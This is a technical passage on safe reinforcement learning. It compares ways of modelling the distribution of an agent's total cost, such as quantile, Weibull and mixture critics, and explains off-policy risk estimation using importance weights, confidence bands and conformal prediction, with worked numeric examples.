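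Action A from the earlier example costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, so its mean cost is 10 and its standard deviation is 30. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives a probability of 0.31 for exceeding 25 and 0.01 for exceeding 80. The true probability is 0.10 in both cases, so the Gaussian overstates the risk about threefold at 25 and understates it about tenfold at 80. The Gaussian's CVaR 0.1 is about 63, but the true value is 100, so a policy that always picks A would wrongly pass a CVaR limit of 70. The Gaussian also gives a 37% probability to negative costs, which cannot occur.

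These errors arise even with the exact mean and standard deviation, so more data would not reduce them. The Gaussian is more accurate when the total is the sum of many small, nearly independent costs. It is inaccurate when most episodes have zero cost and a few have a very high cost, which is typical of a fairly safe policy.

The Gaussian critic is now mainly of historical interest. A 2023 version of WCSAC learns quantiles instead, and recent papers use that version for comparison. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* extends WCSAC to teams of agents, again with CVaR as the safety measure.

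### Fixed bins

In 2017, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos popularized distributional reinforcement learning with a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of possible returns. For costs, the designer divides the range into bins, and a network outputs a probability for each bin. When the recorded totals are complete, the loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the bin containing the recorded cost. The exceedance probability is the sum of the probabilities of the bins above the remaining budget.

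With bins of width 25, the model can match action A's probability of exceeding a limit of 25 by putting 0.9 in the lowest bin and 0.1 in the highest. A limit of 80 falls inside the highest bin, which runs from 75 to 100. If the designer assumes that costs spread evenly within each bin, the estimated probability of exceeding 80 is 0.08. Bin edges should therefore coincide with the limits that matter. The range also matters, because a grid that ends at 100 records a cost of 1,000 as 100. This leaves the probability of exceeding 25 unchanged but makes CVaR far too low.

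Bootstrapping creates another problem, because adding an immediate cost usually moves the values off the grid. The standard remedy splits each value's probability between its two neighbours on the grid, in proportion to how close they are. Suppose the grid values are 10 apart and the next context has a predicted cost of exactly 20. An immediate cost of 1 brings the total to 21, so the method puts probability 0.9 on 20 and 0.1 on 30. The average is still 21, but the distribution now shows a 10% chance of exceeding a cost limit of 25, when the chance should be zero.

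Undiscounted whole-number costs avoid this if the grid values are one unit apart, since every shifted value then lands on the grid. For a limit of 25, the designer needs only the values from 0 to 25 and one more category for everything higher.

### Quantile regression

Quantile critics fix the probabilities and learn the costs. A network might output 25 costs, often called atoms, each representing 4% of episodes. The loss for an atom q at level τ depends on the error e = K − q:

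ρ(e) = τe if e ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|e| if e < 0.

At τ = 0.95, an underestimate adds 19 times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size. The average loss is lowest when q is the 0.95 quantile, the value with 95% of outcomes at or below it. For action A and any q between 0 and 100, the average loss at level 0.95 is 0.045q + 0.095(100 − q). This falls as q rises, so the best prediction is 100. At level 0.85, the average loss rises with q, so the best prediction is 0. At exactly 0.9, it is 9 for every q between 0 and 100, so the data do not determine a single best prediction.

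The simplest way to estimate an exceedance probability is to take the fraction of atoms above the remaining budget. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses 25 levels, at 0.02, 0.06 and so on up to 0.98. For action A, the atoms at 0.94 and 0.98 should be 100, while the one at 0.90 could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The fraction of atoms above 25 is therefore 0.08 or 0.12, while the true probability is 0.10. This grid is too coarse to resolve probabilities well below 4%.

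Most implementations replace the plain absolute error with the quantile Huber loss, which is smooth around zero:

|τ − 1{e < 0}| × L(e), where L(e) = e²/2 if |e| ≤ κ, and κ(|e| − κ/2) otherwise.

The indicator 1{e < 0} is 1 for an overestimate and 0 otherwise. Smoothing shrinks the updates as the error approaches zero, but it also moves the best prediction away from the quantile. For action A at level 0.95, a threshold κ of 1 gives 99.5, which is close enough to the quantile of 100, but a threshold of 100 gives 68. The same distortion appears if a designer divides all costs by 100 to help training and leaves κ at 1. κ should therefore be small compared with the spread of the costs.

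Recent work usually uses quantile critics. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses an implicit quantile network, which takes the level τ as an input and returns the matching cost. Training draws levels at random instead of using a fixed list. To estimate CVaR, the method samples levels from the top fraction δ and averages the costs the network returns. To estimate the exceedance probability, it samples levels between 0 and 1 and computes the fraction of returned costs that are above the remaining budget.

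The algorithm adds random noise to the updates of its reward critics to stop them from settling on poor solutions. The cost critic uses an ordinary optimiser because the noise made its quantiles unstable, which led to inaccurate CVaR estimates and constraint violations.

Keswani and colleagues also prove a bound on the CVaR error. If d is the root-mean-square error of the quantiles over all levels, then

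|estimated CVaR δ − true CVaR δ| ≤ d/√δ.

This is because CVaR averages the top fraction δ of the quantiles, and in the worst case all the error is in those quantiles. The Gaussian model of action A has d ≈ 27, so the bound for CVaR 0.1 is about 86, while the actual error is 37. For the worst 1%, the bound is ten times d. So a critic with a small overall error can have a large error in the tail.

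The algorithm had the lowest average cost on seven of ten Safety Gymnasium tasks, counting one tie. This is evidence that the whole method trains low-cost policies, but average costs do not show whether its predicted quantiles are right. Keswani and colleagues adjust the penalty on violations using the CVaR of cost in recent real episodes, so that errors in the critic do not affect the adjustment.

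A critic that also guides training tends to underestimate costs. Training shifts the policy toward actions with a low predicted cost, including some whose cost the critic underestimates by chance. Bootstrapping then spreads these underestimates to earlier steps. A critic fitted to a fixed policy does not have this problem, because its errors do not affect which actions the policy chooses.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) counters the tendency with truncated quantile critics. The method trains several cost critics, pools and sorts all their atoms, and drops a set number of the lowest before using the rest as a training target. If action A has ten atoms, nine at 0 and one at 100, dropping two of the zeros leaves one atom in eight at 100. The apparent probability of exceeding 25 rises from 0.10 to 0.125, and the average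 cost from 10 to 12.5. This deliberate bias is useful for training a cautious policy, but the share of atoms above the limit no longer estimates the probability of exceeding it.

In tasks where robots had to stay below a speed limit, the method soon reached test costs near zero, well within its limit of 5. Li and colleagues did not truncate atoms in navigation tasks, where costs are sparse, because dropping too many could hold back learning. They instead pooled the critics' atoms and used a CVaR-based estimate. Comparison with recorded evaluation episodes showed that the critics underestimated costs early in training, and the policies violated the limit, but the bias converged to zero by the end. They conclude that for sparse costs this underestimation is the major bottleneck, more than exploration.

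### A Weibull curve for the tail

If only high costs matter, a model can describe the upper tail and ignore the shape of the rest. Jung and colleagues first learn quantiles and then fit a Weibull distribution to the highest ones:

P(K > k | x) = exp(−(k/s)^α)

The scale s and shape α both depend on the context. The shape determines how fast the tail decays. The tail is exponential at α = 1, heavier for smaller values, and decays about as fast as a Gaussian's at α = 2. The Weibull model learns this rate, which a Gaussian fixes in advance.

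The u-quantile of a Weibull distribution is

q(u) = s × (−ln(1 − u))^(1/α).

Taking logarithms turns the Weibull quantile function into a straight line with slope 1/α and intercept ln s. The training loss is the mean squared difference between the logarithms of the Weibull and learned quantiles. Jung and colleagues use the top eight of their 25 quantile levels, from 0.70 to 0.98.

Suppose the 0.9-quantile of cost is 10 and the 0.99-quantile is 20. Between these quantiles, −ln(1 − u) doubles from 2.30 to 4.61. The cost also doubles, so the shape is 1 and the scale is 10/2.30 ≈ 4.34. The probability of exceeding 30 is then exp(−30/4.34) ≈ 0.001. A Gaussian through the same two quantiles gives about 0.0004.

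Small errors in the quantiles have a large effect further out. If the 0.99-quantile were 25 instead of 20, the shape would fall to 0.76 and the probability of exceeding 30 would rise to 0.005, five times as high. (Extreme-value theory studies when extrapolation of this kind is justified.)

Jung and colleagues compared Gaussian and Weibull models on simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. They allowed the total cost to exceed 15 in at most 10% or 20% of episodes and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. WCSAC with a Gaussian critic met the requirement in the simplest environment but not in the harder ones, although its CVaR limit should have been stricter than the chance constraint. Their own algorithm, which uses the Weibull density when it updates the policy, kept the violation rate close to the chosen level. Because the two algorithms differ in several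 ways, they also ran a more informative test that changed only the distribution inside WCSAC. With a Weibull model, WCSAC met both the 10% and 20% requirements in an environment where the Gaussian version had failed. This is good evidence for using the Weibull model, but it comes from a single environment.

The Weibull model also has a restrictive shape. The paper's theory assumes that the cumulative distribution function rises smoothly and without flat stretches, and action A breaks both conditions. Five of the eight levels used for the fit have a true quantile of 0, which has no logarithm. The network's outputs are always positive, so their logarithms exist, but the fit then depends on how small those outputs are. If the lowest six outputs are 1 and the top two are 100, the fitted curve gives a probability of 0.045 for exceeding a cost of 25 and 0.018 for exceeding 80, when both should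 be 0.10.

### Mixtures and normalising flows

A mixture model adds several simple distributions together. With Gaussian components, the density is

f(k | x) = Σ wᵢ N(k; μᵢ, σᵢ),

where N is the Gaussian density and a network predicts the weights, means and standard deviations from the context. The loss is −log f(K | x), the negative log-likelihood of the recorded cost. The exceedance probability is the weighted sum of the components' own exceedance probabilities. Two components are enough for action A, one at 0 with weight 0.9 and one at 100 with weight 0.1. With standard deviations of 1, the model gives 0.10 for exceeding 25, 0.10 for exceeding 80 and a CVaR 0.1 of about 100.

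A normalising flow starts from a standard Gaussian variable u and passes it through a learned function, K = T(u; x), which is invertible and, for a single cost, can be always increasing. It can stretch or squeeze the Gaussian into many shapes. The density follows from the change-of-variables rule:

log f(k | x) = log φ(u) + log |du/dk|, with u = T⁻¹(k; x),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The loss is again the negative log-likelihood. Since T is increasing, K exceeds the budget exactly when u exceeds T⁻¹(m; x), so the exceedance probability is 1 − Φ(T⁻¹(m; x)).

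Either model can also describe reward and cost together. If the designer writes the return density as f(g | x) × f(R | g, x), the first factor alone gives the exceedance probability. To bootstrap, the designer can sample K′ from the prediction for the next context and use g + γK′ in place of recorded costs.

Likelihood training has trouble with repeated values. If 90% of costs are exactly zero, narrowing a component centered at zero always increases their likelihood. The density there is about 0.36/σ, so reducing σ from 1 to 0.01 raises it from 0.36 to 36, and nothing in the loss stops σ from shrinking further. Training can then keep improving the loss on the zeros while the tail stays inaccurate. The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum σ, by modeling the probability of zero cost separately and fitting a density only to positive costs, or by adding random noise between 0 and 1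 to whole-number costs. Adding noise also requires moving the limit, because a cost above 25 becomes a noisy cost of at least 26.

### Learning the exceedance probability directly

If the requirement is a chance constraint, the designer can skip the distribution and learn the probability itself. Let p(s, m) be the probability that the remaining cost is greater than the budget m, starting from state s. For a Markov state that includes the step number,

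p(s, m) = E[p(s′, m − g)],

where the average is over the policy's action, its cost g and the next state s′. The recursion stops with p = 1 once the budget is negative, and with p = 0 if the episode ends while the budget is still zero or more.

Suppose an episode has two steps and a cost limit of 25. The first step costs 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the second costs 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Before the second step, the probability of exceeding the limit is 0.5 if the remaining budget is 5 and 0 if it is 25. The recursion averages these probabilities to get 0.25 at the start, which is the chance that both costs occur.

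*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) develops a recursion of this form for rewards. The goal is to maximise the probability that the return reaches a threshold. The state includes the return still needed, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning can solve the problem. The equations take the maximum over actions at each step, so assessing a fixed policy means replacing that maximum with an average over the policy's actions.

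Farhi's general equations also multiply the next probability by a discount factor, so the result is not a probability. With a factor of 0.99, an event certain to happen after 100 steps gets a value of about 0.37 instead of 1. The equations for the paper's main example, in which a driver tries to reach a destination within a time budget, omit the factor and are exact.

A critic can be trained similarly to predict a yes-or-no event. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) adds the cost so far, as a fraction of the limit, to the state and trains a safety critic on whether the episode stays within the limit. The paper formally defines the critic's output as the probability of a *safe* episode, so the exceedance probability is one minus that output. Every step of a recorded episode can use the final outcome as its label, or the critic can bootstrap from its prediction a few steps later. A suitable loss is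 the cross-entropy, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a violation and y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Its average is lowest when p equals the true probability.

The discounted label that Mhamed and Gu offer to reduce noise makes distant violations look unlikely. If the agent first exceeds the limit 100 steps from now and the discount factor is 0.99, the safety label is 0.63, although the episode is unsafe. Mhamed and Gu say the label can still count as a probability because it never exceeds 1, but that does not make it the right probability. Farhi's general equations contain the same error.

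A direct critic requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For action A at a limit of 25, it needs to learn only 0.10. But a yes-or-no label omits the size of the cost, so an episode that costs 24 counts the same as one that costs nothing. In the Weibull example, 1,000 episodes would contain one cost above 30 on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. A direct critic would have almost nothing to learn from, whereas the Weibull fit could use the roughly 100 episodes that cost more than 10. This helps only if the tail has the assumed shape. For action A, no episodes cost between 0 and 100, so there are no near misses from which to estimate the risk.

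A critic trained for one event cannot supply CVaR or the probability of exceeding a different limit. Including the budget m as an input removes much of this limitation because, for a fixed policy, the values of p(s, m) at every m contain the same information as the full distribution of the remaining cost.

Such a critic can be trained on many budgets without recording more episodes. Once an episode is over, its cost-to-go at each step is known, so the designer can label that step for any budget by checking whether K is greater than m. This relabelling is valid only if the policy ignores its remaining budget. If the policy becomes more careful as the budget runs low, an episode recorded with a budget of 25 does not show what the policy would have done with a budget of 5.

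## Estimating the risk of a policy that did not collect the data

A density fitted to recorded episodes describes the behaviour policy β, and another policy can have a very different risk. In the two-action example, β picks A and B equally often and exceeds the cost limit of 25 in 5% of episodes. A target policy π that picks A with probability 0.9 exceeds the limit in 9% of episodes. More episodes from β would only make the 5% estimate more precise, and the average cost doesn't show the difference in risk because it is 10 under both policies.

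Averaging the density f(z | x, a) over the next action, weighted by π's probabilities, corrects for that action only. This gives the right answer here, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09, but in an episode with 1,000 actions, the other 999 would still follow β. To correct for them all, a designer can either reweight whole recorded episodes or learn a new distribution that uses π's choices at every step.

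### Weighting recorded episodes

The importance weight of an episode is how much more likely π is than β to choose its recorded actions:

ρ = [π(a₁ | x₁) / β(a₁ | x₁)] × … × [π(a_H | x_H) / β(a_H | x_H)].

In the example, the weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for an episode with action A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for one with action B. The episodes above the limit all contain A and make up 5% of the records, so their weighted share is 1.8 × 0.05 = 0.09.

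Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply these weights to the whole cumulative distribution. Their paper concerns rewards, but the estimate works equally well for costs, with the bad tail at the high end. For n recorded episodes with cost returns G₁ to Gₙ, it is

F̂(g) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ 1{Gᵢ ≤ g},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

To see that this estimate is unbiased, let h stand for one possible complete episode and G(h) for its cost return. The true distribution under π is

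F_π(g) = Σ P_π(h) 1{G(h) ≤ g}, summed over all h.

The probability P_π(h) is a product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each action, and of each cost, reward and next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Everything else cancels in the ratio P_π(h)/P_β(h), which leaves ρ(h). Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by P_β(h) therefore gives

F_π(g) = Σ P_β(h) ρ(h) 1{G(h) ≤ g} = E_β[ρ 1{G ≤ g}].

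F̂(g) is the mean of n draws of the quantity in the brackets, so its expected value is F_π(g) at every cost g. This holds without a model of the environment or a Markov assumption.

Dividing by P_β(h) is valid only if β could have produced every episode that π could produce. This overlap condition requires β(a | x) to be above zero wherever π(a | x) is. Chandak and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that β(a | x) never falls below some fixed positive number in those cases, which keeps the weights bounded. They prove that F̂ then converges to F_π at every cost value simultaneously, even if several behaviour policies collected the episodes.

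There are two ways to get the exceedance probability from the weights. One is 1 − F̂(b), and the other is the weighted tail sum, (1/n) Σ ρᵢ 1{Gᵢ > b}. Both are unbiased, but they can disagree badly in a finite sample, because the weights average 1 only in expectation. Suppose 100 recorded episodes happen to include 55 with action A, six of which cost 100, and 45 with action B. The tail sum is 6 × 1.8/100 = 0.108. F̂(25) is 0.972, which puts the exceedance probability at 0.028. (At a cost of 100, F̂ reaches 1.08, which is impossible for a real distribution.)

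The tail sum is the better choice for rare violations. Its standard error with 100 episodes is about 0.039, compared with 0.081 for 1 − F̂(25), because chance variation in the number of harmless episodes doesn't affect it. Running π itself for 100 episodes would give a standard error of 0.029.

The same weights can correct a model that predicts the cost-to-go from a context partway through an episode. The designer multiplies the training loss for each recorded cost-to-go by the weight of the actions taken after that context.

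### Weights in long episodes

The weight can become large even when the two policies differ only slightly. If β takes one of two actions with probability 0.5 at each step and π takes it with probability 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 whenever that action is taken. A trajectory that takes it at all 100 steps then has a weight of about 13,800.

A run of 100 such actions is very unlikely, and the typical weight for a 100-step episode is about 0.6. The mean squared weight is 2.7, so 100 recorded episodes are as informative as roughly 37 from π itself. Over 1,000 steps, the length of a Safety Gymnasium episode, the mean squared weight is about 21,000. Half of the weights are below 0.007, and a few enormous ones bring the expected average up to 1. Most datasets contain none of these, so the tail sum, though still unbiased, will be far too low nearly every time.

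Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the variance of their estimates grows exponentially with episode length, and that this may be unavoidable without a Markov assumption.

### Clipping, self-normalising and doubly robust estimates

The crudest remedy is to cap the weights. This introduces a bias whose direction depends on which estimate the designer uses. With a cap of 1 in the example, the tail sum falls to 0.05, which is just β's own risk, while 1 − F̂(25) rises to 0.45. A capped tail sum therefore tends to understate the risk and a capped F̂ tends to overstate it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, leave the weights alone and clip the estimate itself, so that F̂ never exceeds 1. (A contextual bandit is a problem with a single decision per episode.)

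Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the sample of 100 episodes, it gives 0.108/1.08 = 0.10, and the two ways of calculating the exceedance probability now agree. The estimate is biased in small samples. With one episode, the weight cancels out and the estimate describes β. The bias disappears as the data grow, but if one weight is much larger than the others, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether that episode exceeded the limit.

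A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a fitted model. Let M(g | x, a) be the model's probability that the cost is at most g after action a, and let M(g | x, π) be its average over π's actions. Huang and colleagues use

F̂_DR(g) = (1/n) Σ { M(g | xᵢ, π) + ρᵢ [1{Gᵢ ≤ g} − M(g | xᵢ, aᵢ)] }.

The first term is the model's prediction for π, and the rest corrects it by the model's weighted errors on the recorded actions. Suppose the model puts A's chance of exceeding the limit at 8% when it is really 10%, and correctly puts B's at zero. The model alone predicts 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 for π. The correction adds, on average, 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.02 = 0.018, which gives the true value of 0.09. The estimator is called doubly robust because, even if the designer has to estimate β as well, the result converges to the truth as long as either the model or the estimate of β converges to the truth.

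Huang and colleagues split the variance into parts, which shows how much the model can help. The model removes noise from which actions β happened to take, but not the randomness of the cost once the context and action are fixed. In the example, a perfect model cuts the standard error of 1 − F̂(25) from 0.081 to 0.038. This is barely below the plain tail sum's 0.039, because most of the noise comes from the violations when they are rare.

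The doubly robust estimate can also be negative, or fall as g rises. Huang and colleagues correct this by replacing the estimate at each cost with the highest value reached up to that cost, then clipping the result to between 0 and 1. They tested the method on two classification datasets converted into one-step decision problems, with a behaviour policy that mixed 10% target policy with 90% random policy. On one dataset, where the model fitted well, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth of the data that weighting needed for the same error. On the other, the model was poor at small sample sizes, and weighting alone did better until the sample grew. They leave episodes with several decisions to future work.

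### A confidence band for the whole distribution

An estimated 9% risk of exceeding the cost limit is of limited use if the data are also compatible with a 20% risk. Chandak and colleagues address this uncertainty in three steps.

The first step is to choose several cost values, called key points. At a key point κ, the quantity ρ 1{G ≤ κ} has mean F_π(κ), so a confidence interval for that mean is also a confidence interval for the distribution at κ. Ordinary intervals work poorly when weights are occasionally huge, so the intervals are computed with a 2015 method by Thomas and colleagues that can handle such weights. Each interval has its own allowed probability of failure, and these probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.05.

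The intervals then extend to all other costs, because a cumulative distribution never decreases. A lower limit at κ is also a lower limit at every higher cost, and an upper limit at κ is also an upper limit at every lower cost. This gives a band with edges

F₋(g) is the largest lower limit at any key point up to g, and F₊(g) is the smallest upper limit at any key point from g upwards.

The last step is to find the worst distribution that fits inside the band. For costs, this is the lower edge F₋, which puts as much probability as possible on high costs. Suppose the highest possible cost is 100, and the intervals for π's CDF are 0.76 to 0.86 at a cost of 0 and 0.87 to 0.95 at a cost of 25. The worst case then has probability 0.76 at 0, 0.11 at 25 and 0.13 at 100.

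| Quantity for π | True value | Upper bound from the band |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 15.75 |
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.9-quantile | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR 0.2 | 50 | 74 |

All four bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence because they come from the same band, but some are more sensitive to the highest possible cost. If that cost were 1,000, the bound on the exceedance probability would still be 0.13, but the bound on CVaR 0.2 would be about 659.

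More key points let the band follow the distribution more closely, but each interval then gets a smaller failure allowance and becomes wider. Chandak and colleagues use 5% of the episodes to choose the key points and allowances, and compute the band from the rest. A designer who cares only about a chance constraint can put a single key point at b and give it the whole allowance.

The band's guarantee holds only if the environment stays the same. If a designer knows that a change in the environment can shift the cumulative distribution by at most some amount at any cost value, widening the band by that amount restores the guarantee. For a 5% chance constraint, a possible shift of 0.05 is too much, since the designer could not use the widened band to certify even a policy that never exceeded the limit.

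Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of treatment for type-1 diabetes, a simulated recommender system, and a grid world in which the agent saw only part of the state, with 30 trials in each. With about 95,000 episodes, the estimated distributions closely matched the true ones. The guaranteed bounds on the average were competitive with those from an earlier method built only for averages, and the bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data required by a specialised method. Bounds on CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median. A bootstrap version, which repeatedly resamples the recorded episodes and recomputes the estimate, gave much narrower intervals but does not guarantee coverage.

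These conditions favoured weighting. The behaviour policies mixed the target policy with random choice, and the target policy made up at least half of each mixture, so the ratio at any one step could not exceed 2. In a further test, users' interests drifted over 1,000 episodes, and the task was to predict the distribution for the next episode. When the drift was fast, the ordinary band missed the true distribution. A version that extrapolated the trend was more accurate.

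### How quickly the uncertainty shrinks

Chandak and colleagues prove that their band has the stated coverage, but not how fast it narrows. Huang and colleagues prove a rate for single decisions. With probability at least 1 − η, their clipped estimate differs from the true cumulative distribution by no more than

ε = 4w ln(4/η)/n + 2√(2v ln(4/η)/n)

at every cost, where w is the largest possible weight and v is the mean squared weight under β. In the example, w is 1.8 and v is 1.64. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.079, so an estimated risk of 9% could really be anything from 1% to 17%. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

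The doubly robust estimate has lower variance, but their bound for it is much looser, at about 0.48 for the same numbers. The proof does not use the model's accuracy, and they describe a tighter bound as an open problem.

If the estimated distribution has an error of ε, the exceedance probability has an error of at most ε. For CVaR δ, with costs between 0 and D, the error can be as large as εD/δ. In the example, this limit is 79 for CVaR 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 100. The error in a quantile has no comparable bound because quantiles can jump, as A's does at the 0.9 level.

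Both methods assume that the designer fixes the number of episodes in advance. If the designer instead keeps checking the results and stops as soon as the policy looks safe, the interval will be misleadingly good too often. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) constructs bands that stay valid whenever the designer stops, again for single decisions. These bands don't require a known limit on the weights. In the paper's example, a trial assigns a new treatment to one patient in five, except in a small high-risk group, where only one in 1,000 receives it. Most weights for the new treatment are 5, but the largest is 1,000, so a bound that scales with the largest weight would be needlessly wide. The same pattern is likely in safety data, since a careful behaviour policy rarely takes risky actions in dangerous contexts.

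### An interval for the next episode

Conformal prediction instead gives a range that is likely to contain the total cost of the next episode. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, distinguish this kind of prediction interval, which has to cover a single outcome, from a confidence interval for an average.

For a fixed policy, the simplest version of conformal prediction sets aside n recorded episodes for calibration. If the next episode comes from the same distribution, its total cost is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 costs. With 99 calibration episodes, the next cost therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration cost, whatever the shape of the distribution. The bound can also depend on the starting state if a model predicts the cost from that state and the method ranks the model's errors instead of the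 raw costs.

If the next episode will come from π, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, weight each calibration episode by the probability of its return under π divided by the probability under β, given the starting state x. For a return y, this ratio equals

w(x, y) = E_β[ρ | x, y],

the average importance weight of all the episodes with that start and that return. The new episode also has a weight, which the method places at an infinite cost as a precaution. The upper limit for a 90% range is the lowest cost at which the weighted share of calibration episodes reaches 90%. If the new episode's own share is above 10%, there is no finite limit.

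The 90% is an average over the draw of the calibration episodes, the starting state and the course of the new episode. Suppose one episode in ten starts in a cluttered room. A range could contain the cost of every episode that starts elsewhere, miss the cost of every episode that starts in the cluttered room, and still have 90% coverage. An upper limit below b is therefore evidence about the risk over all starts combined, but it does not show that P(G > b | x) is at most 10% for the start the agent faces.

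The guarantee also weakens when the weights w are estimated. Foffano and colleagues prove that coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error in w. An average error of 0.1, which is 10% of the average true weight, would reduce a 90% guarantee to 85%.

The experiments used a stock-control problem with episodes of 20 and 40 steps. The behaviour policy acted at random 40% of the time and otherwise followed a good policy. The target policies mixed the same two behaviours but acted at random between 15% and 65% of the time. For the 15% policy, the largest possible weight is about 450 over 20 steps and 200,000 over 40. At 20 steps, a standard conformal method kept its 90% coverage, but its intervals were wide because they were centred on the behaviour policy's returns. Letting the two ends of each interval move separately made the intervals shorter. At 40 steps, a comparison method estimated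 quantiles with importance weights and a bootstrap, and its coverage collapsed unless the two policies were nearly the same. The conformal methods did better, but they estimated w by grouping episodes with the same start and return, which is possible only when both take a limited number of values. A neural network is the natural alternative, but in long episodes nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few are huge, so most networks learn to output zero.

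Another approach is to discard episodes until the rest look as if π had produced them. Zhang and colleagues draw an action for each record from a third policy, with probabilities proportional to π/β, and keep the record if the drawn action matches the recorded one. Drawing from π itself gives the wrong mixture. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and β picks A 20% of the time while π picks it 90% of the time. If the draws come from π, 18% of all records are kept with A and 8% with B, so A makes up only 69% of what remains, compared with 90% under the third policy. Coverage is exact in finite samples if β is known, but holds only in the limit if β is estimated. In their one-step simulations with 500 calibration points, the third-policy method reached the 90% coverage target in every setting. Matching with draws from π failed when π was random, and weighting by estimated densities failed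 when the density model was wrong.

### Learning the target policy's distribution directly

Fitted distributional off-policy evaluation avoids the product of weights by training a critic to learn π's return distribution one step at a time. It uses the bootstrapped update from the previous section, but draws the next action a′ from π instead of using the action that β took. The recorded action a needs no weight because it is an input to the critic. Averaging the trained critic's distributions over π's first action gives the return distribution for π. Like any bootstrapping, the method needs a Markov state, and it replaces the variance of long products with any bias in the fitted model.

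A simple argument bounds that bias. Let W be the largest Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions over all states and actions. For two distributions of cost, the (first-order) Wasserstein distance is the average gap between their matching quantiles. An exact update shrinks W by at least the factor γ. If fitting adds an error of at most e each time, then

W after the update ≤ γ × W before + e,

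and repeated updates bring W down to at most e/(1 − γ), or 100e for γ = 0.99. For an undiscounted episode of H steps, fitted backwards from the end, the bound is He.

A small W does not guarantee an accurate exceedance probability. If every true cost is exactly 25 and every learned cost is 25.01, W is only 0.01, but the estimated probability of exceeding 25 is 1 instead of 0. If the true density is at most L everywhere, the error is at most √(2LW). For whole-number costs, the designer can avoid the problem by moving the threshold to 25.5. An outcome then has to shift by at least 0.5 to cross the threshold, so the error is at most 2W.

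The weak point of these bounds is e, which depends on the worst state and action, even if β almost never recorded them. A low training loss is little evidence of accuracy for such rarely recorded states and actions. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* that quantile learning can converge to a distribution that differs from the true one, even in small problems that use a table instead of a network.

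Their method uses conformal prediction to correct such a model. It is designed for tasks without an end, whose full returns nobody can observe, and it needs weights only over short stretches:

1. Train a return distribution for π on part of the data, using the update above.
2. For each calibration step, add up k recorded rewards and complete the total with a random draw from the learned distribution, discounted by γᵏ.
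3. Weight this total by the k action ratios, and by a density ratio that compares how common its first state is among new starts and in the calibration data.
4. Resample the totals in proportion to their weights, and measure how far each falls from the model's predicted average.
5. Use a high quantile of these errors as the margin on either side of the prediction for a new state, and repeat with fresh samples to combine many intervals.

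A large k relies more on real outcomes, and a small k keeps the weights manageable. The coverage guarantee shows both effects. For a nominal level of 90%, coverage in the limit of a large calibration set is at least

0.9 − ½E|ŵ − w| − √(2LγᵏE[W]),

where ŵ is the estimated weight. Like the guarantee of Foffano and colleagues, it averages over starting states and calibration data. It can also be weak. With exact weights, γ = 0.8, k = 2, L = 0.16 and an average W of 0.1, it promises only 76%.

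Measured coverage was much better. In a two-state problem with 400 recorded sequences of 30 steps, Gan and colleagues found off-policy coverage of 87% for k = 1, 91% for k = 2 and 94% for k = 8, while the average interval length grew from 7.6 to 9.3. Intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles contained the return less often than intended. But the two policies were similar (their probabilities of switching state were 0.4 and 0.8 for one, and 0.5 and 0.7 for the other), and the strong discount made rewards more than a few steps ahead matter little. For an undiscounted cost return, γᵏ is 1, so increasing k no longer automatically shrinks the model's error. The theorem also requires a bounded density, which whole-number costs do not have.

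### Unknown behaviour policies and missing actions

When a human driver or doctor chose the actions, there is no log of each action's probability, as there can be with software. The usual substitute is to fit a model of β to the recorded actions and use the model's probabilities in the weights. The estimated distribution is then biased, but it converges to the true distribution if the records include everything that influenced β's choices. Chandak and colleagues note that their guaranteed band no longer applies because it requires unbiased estimates, but the approximate bootstrap intervals can still be used.

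If β used information that the log omits, the error can persist however much data is collected. Suppose action A has a cost of 100 when the floor is wet, which is 10% of the time, and no cost otherwise. A human operator who can see the floor picks A 50% of the time when it is dry and 10% of the time when it is wet, but the log doesn't record the floor's condition. The operator therefore picks A in 46% of episodes, and 1% of all episodes have a cost of 100. The policy π picks A 90% of the time regardless of the floor, so its true risk is 9%. With the operator's probability of picking A estimated as 0.46, the weight for A is 0.9/0.46 ≈ 1.96, and the estimated risk is only about 2%. If the log included the operator's actual probabilities, each episode with a cost of 100 would have a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the estimate would be 9%, even without any record of the floor.

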